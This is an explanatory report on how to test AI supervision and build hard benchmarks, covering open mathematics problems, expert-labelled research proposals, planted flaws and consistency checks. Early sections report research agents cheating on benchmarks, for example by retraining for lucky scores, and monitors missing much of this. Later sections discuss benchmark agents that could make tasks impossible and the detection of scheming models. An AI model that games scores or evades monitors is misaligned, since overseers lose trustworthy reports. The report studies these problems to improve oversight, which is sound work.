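Each benchmark measures how much of the distance between the untrained model's score and a perfect score of 1 a method closes. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this fraction over three to five benchmarks. If a method closes 60% of the distance on two benchmarks and none on a third, the ordinary average is 40% but the geometric mean is zero, so an agent gains nothing from a trick that works on only some of the benchmarks.

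The researchers kept one more benchmark hidden from the agents, and a monitoring model checked the agents' code for signs of cheating before training began. They used a benchmark only if the untrained model scored between 0.05 and 0.9 and it had at least 25 independently graded samples. For all ten behaviours, the leading method also improved scores on the hidden benchmark. When agents worked on a single benchmark, their results did not carry over to others.

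The researchers used the hidden benchmark to help choose which methods to test further, so it was no longer a neutral test of those methods. They used a separate audit instead, in which another model invents new scenarios and talks with the trained model over several turns.

A second monitor, which read the agents' full records afterwards, found cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, or 2.4%. Most of these agents had trained the same model again, hoping to get a higher score by luck. The true rate could be higher. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, gave models 169 long records of AI research that contained cheating and asked which commands were responsible. The best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 64.9 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed commands and false accusations. Pointing to the exact command is harder than flagging a suspicious record, but the result suggests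 that monitors still miss a lot of cheating.

Held-out domains can catch shortcuts that private or newly written questions would miss. If a researcher wrote new mathematics problems and collected solutions from the same models, the most common answer would probably still be right most of the time, so choosing it would still work as a shortcut. A new domain protects against memorization, as new questions do, and also removes many of the habits of the people who built the first dataset.

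### Selecting questions that models fail

Designers can also make a test hard by keeping only the questions that current models get wrong, as Phan and colleagues did for Humanity's Last Exam. This makes comparisons unfair to the models used to choose the questions. Suppose models A and B each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. If a designer keeps only the 30 questions that A missed, A scores zero and B scores about 70%, although the two models are equally able.

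The bias can also exaggerate the benefit of an oversight method. Suppose, as in the earlier debate example, that adding an opponent raises a judge's accuracy by 20 points when the model is wrong and lowers it by 5 when the model is right. If A is the model, the net gain is 0.3 × 20 − 0.7 × 5, or 2.5 points, on all 100 questions, but 20 points on the 30 that A missed. Researchers who filter questions should therefore use a different model in the experiment or mix the filtered questions with others.

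### Hard tests written by AI agents

AI agents can now write entire benchmarks, so they could replace saturated tests much faster than people can. But machine-written multiple-choice questions seem especially prone to shortcuts, such as picking the answer from the options alone. GPQA's designers took steps to prevent this. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* found that a model could score 34% this way on SuperGPQA, a larger set made with the help of a language model, compared with 10% for guessing.

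In AutoBenchmark, another part of their October 2026 work, Li and colleagues asked an agent based on Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 to write tests for AI research agents. In each of ten rounds, the agent produced ten tasks, with grading rules and a reference solution. Muse Spark 1.1 and a weaker model, Muse Glimmer, then tried the tasks, and the agent used their results to revise the benchmark.

An agent rewarded when solvers fail can easily succeed by making the tasks impossible. A broken task and a hard one can produce the same low score. The system therefore ran the agent's reference solution first and rejected the tasks if that solution scored below 0.9. A judging model also checked whether each benchmark was valid, correct, feasible and useful. In one round, the solvers scored 47.4, the lowest score so far, but the judge found the tasks infeasible, so the agent had to continue from an earlier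 version.

The review also caught faults that made tasks too easy. Some evidence files that were supposed to be neutral contained the answers. Two programming tasks used textbook bugs that the solvers had probably memorised. In both cases, a high score would have wrongly suggested that the subject was too simple.

Even valid tasks might be hard only for the models the agent had learned to defeat. Li and colleagues checked this with two models whose results the agent never saw, testing Nvidia's Nemotron on every version and Claude Opus 5 on only the best one. The table shows scores on benchmarks from runs with different amounts of human direction. A lower score means a harder test. In Rebuttal Bench, a model decides whether a scientific paper's authors have answered a reviewer's criticism.

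| Human direction | Muse Spark 1.1 | Nemotron | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None; the agent chose the subject | 90 | 80 | 98.0 |
| Rebuttal Bench, one sentence | 84.4 | 81 | 83.1 |
| Rebuttal Bench, detailed instructions and selected sources | 43.5 | 39.1 | 65.9 |

Without human direction, the agent produced tests that were already close to saturated. Detailed instructions made the benchmark much harder for the outside models too, so its difficulty was not specific to the Muse models. Each benchmark had only ten tasks, so the exact scores are uncertain. Choosing the round with the lowest Muse Spark score also makes that model look somewhat worse than it is, and this bias affects the outside models less.

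Outside solvers cannot reveal every fault. Muse Spark 1.1 wrote the tasks, graded the answers and judged the quality of the benchmark. If it misinterpreted a reviewer's criticism, the same mistake could enter the answer key, appear in the reference solution and pass its own review. A better model that interpreted the criticism correctly would then lose marks, making the task look hard.

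## Can problems that nobody has solved serve as tests?

If nobody has solved a problem, its solution cannot have leaked into a model's training data, and failed attempts by experts are good evidence that people find it hard. Researchers can still score answers to some of these problems because a computer can check whether a new solution is correct.

### Checking an answer without an answer key

A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows differ in exactly half their positions. For example, the rows (+1, +1) and (+1, −1) form a Hadamard matrix. In any larger one, the number of rows must be divisible by four, and for years 668 was the smallest such number without a known example.

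A grid of that size has 446,224 entries, so there are far too many ways to fill it in for a computer to try them all. Checking one grid is easy. A matrix H with n rows is a Hadamard matrix if

H × Hᵀ = n × I

Here Hᵀ is H with its rows turned into columns, and I has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. For n = 668, a program can check H in seconds by confirming that each of the 222,778 pairs of rows differs in exactly 334 places. A programmer can write this check from the definition, without an example of such a matrix.

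This problem belongs to a collection called FrontierMath: Open Problems. Each problem in the collection comes with such a program, which Epoch AI calls a verifier on its *FrontierMath* page. In August 2026, Epoch AI provisionally marked the Hadamard problem as solved by AI, after an Anthropic researcher reported a solution and credited three people and Claude.

Usually, a verifier can confirm a solution, such as a matrix of order 668, but can't confirm that none exists. Some solutions may be too large to check. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* estimates from rough guesses that at least 10% of the problems, and probably less than 40%, have no solution that a verifier could accept. Some verifiers provide strong evidence instead of proof. For example, a model that can factor certain very large numbers quickly has almost certainly found a new method, but the factors don't prove that the method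 works in general.

### Choosing open problems

Working mathematicians propose problems for the collection, and a board of three mathematicians decides whether they are notable enough. At the lowest of four levels, a problem must be at least ten years old and at least two independent teams must have worked on it. A solution at the highest level would be a candidate for one of the year's best results in all of mathematics.

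Epoch AI has no correct solutions to the unsolved problems, so it tests their verifiers on similar problems with known solutions. This doesn't catch every fault. In July 2026, when the collection grew to 50 problems, Epoch AI removed two because their verifiers would not reliably recognise correct solutions. It has also removed problems that turned out not to be important enough, including the first one AI had solved, a 2019 conjecture that Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* had described as moderately interesting.

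Skuse's *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks* reports that in spring 2026, AI had solved one of the 15 problems then in the collection. A commenter at the newsletter Understanding AI put the August count at 3 of 50, mostly among the less interesting problems. Deciding who solved a problem can be harder than checking the solution. Epoch AI first credited people with solving a problem about a symmetry group called M23, because the solution's authors could not separate their own ideas from the AI's. In September, it introduced the label "human + AI" for problems that people would probably not have solved without AI.

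### Proofs that a computer can check

Many important questions require a proof rather than an object such as a matrix. Mathematicians can write proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. This is laborious, but it lets researchers score work on far more kinds of problems.

Epoch AI used Lean for a second benchmark, which draws on the hundreds of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a public catalogue of them, picked 68 important and difficult problems from the 652 still open. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that five models each attempted every problem once, with a budget of $300 per attempt. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems and the other four solved none. Astra solved three more in further attempts with larger budgets, but all the attempts together cost over $220,000.

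The benchmark may understate what models can do because they must both find a proof and translate it into Lean. An OpenAI model's solution to another Erdős problem, the unit distance conjecture, filled 18 pages. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to prove from first principles a result that the paper could cite.

### Solutions kept secret

First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, uses problems that people have solved without publishing the solutions. A model's training data therefore doesn't contain the solutions, but researchers know that each problem has a reasonably short proof.

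For *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), contributors promised not to discuss their problems with AI systems that might store them. They then tried the problems on several leading models in a controlled setting. The organisers dropped one problem that a model had reduced to a published result, and another whose solution followed quickly from a paper a model found. Another expert checked each human solution.

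Referees who don't know which system wrote a solution then grade it, as they would for a journal. Four systems attempted the second batch in May and June 2026, and seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution. The referees often found that solutions worked out routine steps in detail but gave little justification for the hardest ones. Some solutions cited papers that did not contain the claimed result. Abouzaid told Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences that one of the main findings was "how hard it is to check these solutions".

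The third batch followed in October. Five systems had 24 hours and one attempt per problem, and wrong answers now lost points, so a system could do better by skipping a problem. According to First Proof (2026), each of the ten problems was solved by at least one system. ProofCouncil, which combines several models, solved nine for $1,888, and GPT-6 Astra alone solved seven for $36. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that MerLean solved four, although it also used Astra, that Anthropic's Siege solved three of the five problems it chose to answer, and that a system built on the freely downloadable Kimi K3 solved none.

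### Questions without a proof checker

The UQ collection extends the idea beyond mathematics. Its designers started with about three million unanswered posts on 80 Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites, according to a summary of *Assessing Language Models on Unsolved Questions*. They filtered the posts by age, views and votes, screened what was left with models, and had people review the result. Of the 500 questions they kept, 395 are about science, including mathematics, and the rest range from technology to history and science fiction.

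Models screen each answer first, on the theory that judging an answer is easier than producing one. People then check the answers that pass. By June 2026, they had confirmed answers to ten questions, according to UQ's *About Unsolved Questions*. The models' approval was a poor predictor of whether people would confirm an answer. The models passed 88 of GPT-5's answers and 75 of o3 Pro's, but people had confirmed none of GPT-5's and only four of o3 Pro's. Some of the others may be right but not yet checked by a qualified volunteer.

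An unanswered post is also weaker evidence of difficulty than an old conjecture, since the right expert may never have seen it.

| Collection | Has anyone solved the problems? | Means of checking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath: Open Problems | No | A program for each problem | AI had solved 3 of 50 by August 2026 |
| FrontierMath Erdős | No | Lean | GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of 68 within the standard budget |
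| First Proof, third batch | Yes, but not in public | Expert referees | The best system solved 9 of 10 |
| UQ | Not on Stack Exchange | Models, then people | People had confirmed 10 of 500 by June 2026 |

### Tasks with no fixed ceiling

In an optimisation task, a system tries to get the best result it can, so the task can be a useful test even if people have already succeeded at it. Epoch AI gives three examples. PostTrainBench measures how well AI agents can turn a newly pretrained model into a more useful one. In ALE-bench, systems write programs that find good solutions to problems with many constraints, such as scheduling. AlgoTune measures how much a system can speed up numerical software.

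The best human result on such a task, such as the score of 51.1% on PostTrainBench, is only a reference point. Suppose a human-written program takes ten seconds, one model cuts this to two seconds, and a later model cuts it to one. Researchers can still tell the models apart even though both have passed the human result.

The drawback is that nobody may know the best possible score. If models' best time stops improving at one second, they may have reached a limit of the hardware or of their own ability. Later models may also have read earlier solutions, so a new record could depend heavily on the last one. Epoch AI partly avoids this in its mathematics collection by marking a record-breaking problem as solved once a model first beats the existing record. The new record is a less meaningful target because people have spent less time trying to beat it.

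### How fast problems are disappearing

Well-known conjectures used to stay open for a long time. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* estimated a half-life of about 100 years, based on conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia. At that rate, mathematicians would resolve about one in 300 open conjectures every six months.

In December 2026, the LessWrong post *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The counts for the two periods come from lists of different problems, but the change is far too large for this to explain. If the pace continued, half of the problems on such a list would be resolved in about 11 months.

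One of the problems was the Riemann hypothesis, a statement from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with Claude and released the proof in Lean on 20 November. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) explains that mathematicians had already agreed on a formal version of the statement, so they could certify the proof before anyone had written a complete human-readable version.

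Less famous problems are being solved too. In October, OpenAI released results on 372 of about 4,000 open problems it had given a model. About 63% were full solutions, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most came from a single prompt to a single agent. The number of open problems in Bloom's Erdős catalogue fell from 692 in the spring to 652 by the start of September.

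New problems are easy to find. The website Left to Solve lists 57,410, of which 1,939 are stated in Lean. But the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) warns that people are using up the good ones and cannot replace them. Most possible problems, such as finding a very distant digit of pi, would teach mathematicians little.

This shortage matters less for testing supervision than for mathematics. A problem can be useless to mathematicians and still give a judge a demanding proof to assess. But experts have attempted obscure problems less often, so researchers would know less about how hard they are.

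### The price of using unsolved problems

A problem is a clean test only until someone publishes a solution, because later models may learn that solution in training. Epoch AI therefore retires solved problems from the Open Problems collection and gives no percentage scores. It can be less strict with the Erdős benchmark, where it can compare models on problems that were still unsolved when the models' training data ended. But this leaves fewer problems for each new generation of models.

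Scores based on so few problems are also imprecise. On the Erdős benchmark, GPT-6 Astra solved two of 68 problems and the other models solved none. This lead is weak evidence that Astra is better, because when two equally able models solve two problems between them, one model solves both about half the time. Repeated attempts give better evidence, since Astra solved one problem in all six attempts and the other in all four. On First Proof's third batch, the 20-point difference between ProofCouncil and Astra has a standard error of about 17 points if their results are treated as independent. The project's first paper, *First Proof* (2026), said that ten questions were too few to make a benchmark.

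Nobody knows in advance how difficult an open problem is. A model may fail because the problem is too hard for it or because no solution exists. A problem may also have stayed open only because few people tried it. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI models 200 conjectures chosen at random from recent mathematics papers. The models produced 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs. Another copy of the model reviewed these and accepted 84%, but no experts checked them. The median attempt cost under $2 at each of three stages. A benchmark of random recent conjectures would therefore be much easier than Bloom's 68 problems, even though both sets consisted of open problems.

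Some of the counterexamples relied on careless wording. One used the trivial group, which has only one element, to refute a conjecture about groups. The conjecture's authors probably never meant to include that group. A proof checker would have accepted the counterexample if the formal statement had the same gap.

Success rates from different years are hard to compare because each batch contains different problems. ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more problems in First Proof's third batch than in its second, but the page limit for the human proofs had risen from 8 to 12 and the grading had changed. The survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026) advises against pooling the two batches.

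Several models can attempt a fresh batch of problems at the same time, so that they all face the same problems and none could have seen the solutions. First Proof does this, and plans another batch for January 2027. Simultaneous testing shows which model is ahead but not how much models have improved since the last batch. Researchers could estimate the improvement by testing an older model on each new batch. They can't test a new model on the old problems instead, because those solutions are now public.

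### Measuring capability or supervision

Tests scored by Lean or a verifier measure what models can do, but not whether a person could have caught a mistake. They also don't meet Cotra's criterion for fuzzy tasks, because a checker can supply the training signal. Epoch AI sells access to its verifiers, and OpenAI was the only buyer as of November 2026.

First Proof comes closer to testing supervision because people judge the solutions. But the referees' role is to score the AI systems, and the organisers don't check the referees' verdicts against a more reliable answer.

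A proof checker also leaves some work for people. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* divides a journal referee's work into five functions and finds that a proof assistant such as Lean performs only one of them and part of another. Someone still has to decide whether the formal statement means what mathematicians intended, and a supervisor could get this wrong even if every proof were valid. When OpenAI released its October results, 42% of them had complete Lean proofs. A few days later, Leech and colleagues noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

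### Hiding the checker from the judge

Researchers could still use a checkable problem to test supervision by having the judge accept or reject a solution without the checker, then using the checker to score the verdict. This design is inferred from the methods described so far, and no published study appears to have tried it on open problems.

For example, researchers could take a correct Hadamard matrix and change one entry, as in Leike's proposal to plant a subtle flaw. Every pair that includes the altered row would then fail, but that is only 667 of the 222,778 pairs. A judge who compared 100 random pairs by hand would find the flaw about 26% of the time. A second model might raise this rate by directing the judge to the faulty row, or lower it by directing the judge elsewhere. Researchers could use the program to check the verdicts in seconds.

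This example mostly tests whether a judge can find an error in a large object. Proofs would also test understanding, but they are harder to score. If Lean accepts a proof, the researchers know it is valid, but a model's written argument may be correct even if the model fails to produce a Lean version.

Debate offers a way around this. Once Lean has accepted a proof or disproof of a conjecture, researchers know whether it is true. They could then have one model argue that the conjecture is true and another that it is false, without showing the judge the Lean result. For example, GPT-6 Astra disproved Erdős problem 74, so any argument for that conjecture must contain a mistake. The judge could still choose the right side for a bad reason, so researchers should also ask the judge where the losing argument goes wrong.

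Such an experiment would need a balanced mix of right and wrong solutions. A judge who rejected all of Astra's 68 attempts on the Erdős benchmark would have been right 97% of the time without reading any of them. The researchers would also have to run the experiment before publishing the result, or stop judges from looking it up.

The closest existing work, *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026), tests automatic judges on First Proof's second batch. It builds a benchmark from solutions on which the referees agreed, and compares the errors that a judge finds with those in the referees' reports. To keep the judges from looking up the reports, the researchers banned the First Proof website and checked which pages the judges visited. But because the reports are the ground truth, a judge would get no credit for finding a real error that the referees missed. A proof checker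 would not have this limitation, so it is most valuable for testing judges that may be better than the available experts.

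## How can supervision be tested where answers cannot be checked?

Some tasks have no equivalent of a proof checker, which can settle whether a proof is valid. No program can settle whether a research plan is promising, a company's strategy is sound, or a long report draws the right conclusion from its evidence. Experts judge such fuzzy tasks by experience and often disagree. To test supervision on these tasks, researchers can treat expert opinion as the ground truth or look for other evidence that a supervisor was right.

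### When experts disagree about the parts

Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, gives the example of deciding whether a picture contains a bus. Most people would struggle to write down the rule they use, but their verdicts are reliable. Fuzzy tasks are hard to supervise when human judgement is systematically wrong. In the 19th century, most physicists accepted that light travels through a substance called the aether, despite a lack of evidence for it. A panel of physicists in 1880 would probably have agreed that a proposal to do without the aether was poor. An experiment that used the panel's verdict as ground truth would have penalised any supervisor who was right.

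Many oversight methods divide a large question into smaller ones that people can judge. The paper considers whether a new AI system is scheming, meaning that it covertly pursues a goal of its own. Part of the answer might depend on an experiment with a weaker model that researchers deliberately trained to misbehave. Somebody then has to decide how much the experiment reveals about the new system, and experts may disagree about that too. Existing methods assume that one person can judge each part correctly. Dividing the task still helps if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but the paper leaves open whether this is true of AI safety research.

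An answer key that depends on several expert judgements can be much less reliable than any one of them. Suppose a conclusion depends on five judgements, and the majority of experts is right about each one 90% of the time. If the majority's errors on different judgements are independent, it will be right about all five only 59% of the time.

Researchers also need to know whether a supervisor has combined the parts properly. Suppose ten studies suggest that a system is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being misleading. If the mistakes are unrelated, the chance that all ten mislead is about one in ten million, but if all ten rely on the same doubtful assumption, it could be as high as 20%. A supervisor could therefore assess every study correctly and still be far too confident in the final report.

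### Expert opinion as an answer key

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether AI models can judge research proposals as experienced researchers do. Each of the benchmark's 92 items is a pair of proposals for AI safety research, and the model must pick the one an expert preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the expert labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people.

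Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. It first read 93 proposals that people had written for a research fellowship and worked out questions that might have prompted them. It then wrote three proposals for each question in a final set of 45, making 135 in all. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals from 1 to 5 and said how confident they were. Four of them scored each proposal separately, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

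Before discussion, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, barely more than chance. Discussion alone did not help, as researchers in different pairs agreed 49% of the time afterwards across all levels of confidence. But agreement was 68% among judgements that a researcher called strongly confident after the discussion. Baig and colleagues kept only these judgements, and only when the researcher's scores for the two proposals differed by at least two points. They also limited each proposal to ten appearances, because one would otherwise have been in 40 of 166 proposal pairs.

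Each label is therefore the opinion of one confident researcher. To estimate how well another expert would do, Baig and colleagues took a score for each proposal from a random member of the other discussion pair. These scores favoured the same proposal as the label 77% of the time. The more usual comparison, with a single researcher who had scored both proposals, gave 83% agreement but covered only 50 of the 92 pairs of proposals.

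A rough calculation shows what 77% agreement could mean. Suppose every pair has a right answer, the label and the second opinion each match it with probability r, and their mistakes are unrelated. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

r² + (1 − r)² = 0.77

This gives an r of about 0.87, so about 13% of the labels would be wrong. A perfect judge would then score 87%, and an oversight method that improved judgement by ten points would appear to improve it by about seven. The labels could be more accurate than this, because the second opinions had not passed the same confidence filter. They could also be less accurate, because researchers can agree on a mistaken belief, as physicists once did about the aether.

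The recorded discussions help explain the disagreements. About 37% arose because a researcher had misread a proposal, found it confusing, did not know of earlier work, or was unsure how closely the proposal had to answer the question. More time would probably have resolved many of these. Another 23% came from different expectations, such as how well a technique would work, which an experiment might settle. But 21% came from different views of how much importance, novelty and feasibility should count, and experiments cannot resolve those differences.

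The researchers had ten minutes per proposal on average, including the discussion. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* thought that neither the researchers nor the models, which could not search the web, had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The benchmark may therefore measure agreement with experts' first impressions more than with their best judgement.

### Scores near chance

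A model that guessed on 92 pairs would usually score between 40% and 60%, so Fable 5's result is only just distinguishable from chance. It was also the best of 19 models. If all 19 had guessed independently, at least one would reach about 60% more than a third of the time. The best evidence of some skill is that the model's score rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer. It improved by the same amount when it scored the proposals one at a time.

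Fable 5 scored higher, at 69%, on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If that figure comes from the same runs as the 60%, the model was right on only about four of the other 18 pairs. Baig and colleagues had told the researchers and the models not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models still favored the closer answer. Removing the question raised their accuracy on these 18 pairs by 17 percentage points. A score well below 50% can therefore result from a consistent preference for the wrong quality.

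Models that do well on other tests can still do poorly on this one. Baig and colleagues note that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol performed near chance, although they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. In Hong's trial of real work at Epoch AI, the two models that led Epoch's general index of AI capabilities also fell short of the standard for an employee.

TASTE can already test models as supervisors of research. It is less suitable for sandwiching, because current models pick the better proposal only slightly more often than chance and so could give a human judge almost no help. Better models might make it more suitable, but the labels could not show whether a model had outperformed the ten researchers.

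### Four substitutes for an answer key

Researchers can sometimes test supervision without knowing the right answer to each question, provided they know something else about it.

| Substitute | What researchers need to know | What they can measure |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | How they made one version of an answer worse | Whether a supervisor notices the damage |
| Ruling-out labels | One wrong option for each question | Average accuracy |
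| Consistency checks | A rule that correct answers would follow | Contradictions between answers |
| Delayed outcomes | What eventually happened | The accuracy of predictions |

### Planted flaws

Leike's proposal to plant subtle flaws works like a randomised medical trial if chance decides whether each supervisor sees the original answer or the damaged copy. Researchers can then calculate

D = P(reject | damaged) − P(reject | original)

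A supervisor who accepts everything or rejects everything has a D of zero. An oversight method that raises D from 0.2 to 0.5 has helped supervisors respond to the damage.

Researchers can test supervision on fuzzy tasks by giving supervisors an original answer and a deliberately damaged copy. They only need to know that the copy is worse, not whether the original is good. For instance, they could change a cost in a business plan so that the recommendation no longer follows. If the original has flaws that nobody has found, supervisors may reject both versions, which makes the test less sensitive but does not reward the wrong verdict.

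*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) describes an early experiment of this kind at OpenAI. People looked for flaws in summaries that answered questions about a text, with or without criticisms written by a model. Other people had written some of the summaries to mislead. The criticisms helped people find about 50% more flaws in summaries written by models, and also helped with the misleading ones. The study also found evidence that models may be able to detect flaws that they do not mention. But people could read the source text themselves, so the task was not beyond their ability.

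*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, OpenAI's later study of code review, used planted flaws for training as well as testing. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT, then described each bug as if they had found it in a review. The researchers used these descriptions to judge whether a critic had found the bug. The trained critics also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer imaginary ones.

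However, a judge might notice the tampering instead of the flaw. An inserted sentence may differ in style from the text around it, or a changed number may no longer match one on the next page. A judge who rejects the answer for that reason may still miss a mistake that was part of the original reasoning. The code study provides some evidence against this explanation. It also included mistakes that the model had made naturally, and on these, people preferred the critics' reviews to human ones 63% of the time.

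Researchers could measure how much editing alone raises rejections by adding a placebo, a harmless edit of the same size as the one that introduces the flaw. Suppose supervisors reject 20% of untouched answers, 35% of those with a harmless edit, and 50% of those with a flaw. Editing alone then accounts for 15 points of the 30-point increase, and the flaw accounts for the other 15.

Planted flaws may also differ from the mistakes that models make. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* predicts that models will make mistakes that people would not. For example, a model might name the file for a secret test of scheming in a way that reveals the test's purpose to the system being tested. A person planting errors is unlikely to think of this error. Training on human approval also removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss, so real errors could be harder to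 find than planted ones.

Particular errors are also easier to plant than poor overall judgements. Researchers can remove the control group from a proposed experiment, and most experts would agree that this makes the proposal worse. It is harder to make a promising line of research unpromising without changing anything else. A supervisor could therefore find every planted flaw and still choose badly between two sound proposals.

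The institute's researchers suggest a larger version of the test, in which one team has an AI agent hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team tries to find them with AI help. Some errors could span several papers, such as a faulty assumption they share. The test would show which kinds of errors escape review.

So far, there is limited evidence on judges weaker than the model they judge. OpenAI's critic models found more bugs than paid reviewers did, but people had planted the test bugs and could explain every one. A stronger model could plant flaws that no person would think of. Researchers would then need a way to confirm that the changes made the answer worse.

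### Experts who can only rule options out

A question may need more knowledge than any one expert has. For example, a cardiologist may be sure that a patient's illness is not a heart condition without knowing what it is. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* uses the complementary labels described earlier to estimate a model's accuracy from such partial knowledge.

A model with accuracy A is wrong on a share 1 − A of the questions. If the expert is equally likely to rule out any of the K − 1 wrong options, there is one chance in K − 1 that the excluded option is the one the model picked. Writing q for the share of questions on which the model picks the excluded option gives

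A = 1 − (K − 1)q

This formula gives the earlier figure of 70% for a model that picks the excluded one of four options 10% of the time.

The formula depends on each option being equally likely to be chosen. To ensure this, the paper assigns each option its own specialist. For every question, researchers choose one specialist at random and ask whether that specialist's option is the answer. A "no" rules the option out, and a "yes" provides an ordinary label. Because the choice is random, experts cannot exclude only the most obviously wrong options.

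For 1,000 questions with four options each, this procedure should produce about 250 ordinary labels and 750 exclusions. If a model is right 70% of the time, the paper's method of combining them estimates its accuracy with a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points. The standard error would be 2.9 points with the ordinary labels alone and 1.4 with a full answer key. Exclusions are less informative when questions have more options. To match one ordinary label, researchers would need about four exclusions if each question has four options, but more than 12 if each has ten.

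Mistakes by the experts cause more trouble, especially when the model is strong. If 5% of the exclusions rule out the right answer, a model that is right 95% of the time will pick the excluded option on about 6.3% of questions, and its estimated accuracy will be 81%. In about three quarters of those cases, the mistake is the expert's rather than the model's.

The estimate describes a model's average accuracy and cannot show whether a particular answer is right. Researchers could still use it to test supervision by applying the formula only to the answers that a supervisor accepted. If 10% of accepted answers matched an excluded option when the supervisor worked without an oversight method, and 5% did when the supervisor used it, the share of accepted answers that were right would have risen from 70% to 85%. The supervisor would have to decide which answers to accept without seeing the exclusions.

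The paper tested its estimates on existing benchmarks, including medical and financial ones that imitate a division of labour between specialists. It also used the estimated accuracy to guide an automatic search for better AI agents, which improved their performance. The benchmark questions had known answers, so researchers could confirm that the method worked, but the tests don't show how it would do on questions beyond all the experts together. The method also needs a fixed list of options with one right answer, and most strategies and long reports have neither.

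### Consistency checks

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) tests models without relying on expert knowledge of the answer. Even if nobody can tell whether a model's answer is right, people may know a rule that any set of right answers would follow. If a model gives a bill a 60% chance of passing and, asked separately, a 55% chance of not passing, at least one forecast is wrong, because the two should add up to 100%. Together they are off by at least 15 points, whatever happens to the bill.

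The study applied this idea to chess, forecasting and legal decisions. A chess engine sometimes gave opposing evaluations of equivalent positions. GPT-4 predicted that sports records would get better and then worse over time, although a record can only improve. An AI judge denied a defendant bail, then granted it when the researchers added a felony to the defendant's criminal history. In each case, a person with no special skill could see that something was wrong.

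Of the four substitutes, the chess test most clearly shows people finding mistakes by a model far stronger than themselves. They could do this without knowing which of the contradictory evaluations of the position was correct. However, the contradiction did not reveal which one was correct, so a supervisor who must choose a move still has to decide which to trust.

Passing the checks proves much less than failing them. A forecaster that gives every yes-or-no question a probability of 50% will never contradict itself about whether an event will happen. A model that always prefers the longer of two research proposals will also be consistent. A model trained to pass particular checks might learn to make its wrong answers agree with one another.

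Inconsistency can still be a useful warning sign. Baig and colleagues showed models each pair of proposals in both orders, which should not affect the choice. Some models changed their stated probability by as much as 25 percentage points. The models that changed most tended to match the expert labels least, so inconsistency seems to be related to poor judgement on this task. People supervising a model also check consistency informally. For example, participants in Bowman and colleagues' study reset a conversation to see whether the assistant would repeat a claim.

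For a long report, supervisors could give a model the evidence in several orders and see whether it reaches the same conclusion each time, or ask it whether the conclusion would still hold if one study were wrong. A contradiction would give them a reason to reject the report, but consistent answers could still all depend on the same false assumption.

### Waiting for the outcome

Some questions, such as forecasts, can't be checked when a model answers them but can be checked later. Forecasting contests, such as those on the platform Metaculus, score predictions once the results are known, but they test the forecasters rather than anyone's ability to judge forecasts. To test supervision, researchers could use the same questions, show people two conflicting forecasts with the reasoning behind each, ask which deserves more trust, and score the verdicts after the results came in. To pass this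 test, an oversight method would have to help people pick the better forecast more often.

A single outcome is weak evidence of whether a forecast was good, because an event with an 80% probability fails to happen one time in five. If a model gave 80% to many unrelated events that actually happen 70% of the time, researchers would need about 80 results to be reasonably sure that it was overconfident. Strategy is even harder to evaluate, because a company doesn't learn what would have happened under the plan it rejected.

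The models may also be out of date by the time the results arrive. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* suggests using research that people finished too recently for a model to have seen it in training. An agent could be given the notes and code from partway through a project and continue the work, and researchers could compare its decisions with those of a human team. They would have to make sure that the agent could not look up the result and, in a supervision experiment, that the judges did not know it either.

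Several benchmarks score research judgement against later events. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had models write more than 90,000 proposals from literature published up to 2025, then compared the proposals with work published in 2026. The models matched human researchers in broad direction but did much worse on concrete approaches. This comparison measures how well a model predicts what a field will do. A brilliant proposal that nobody pursued would score badly, and so would a correct objection to the aether made while physicists still believed in it.

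*LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* introduces TastyBench, which ranks papers by how quickly their citation counts grow and tests whether models can predict which will rank higher. This requires no experts, but citations also depend on fashion and on how well known the researchers are.

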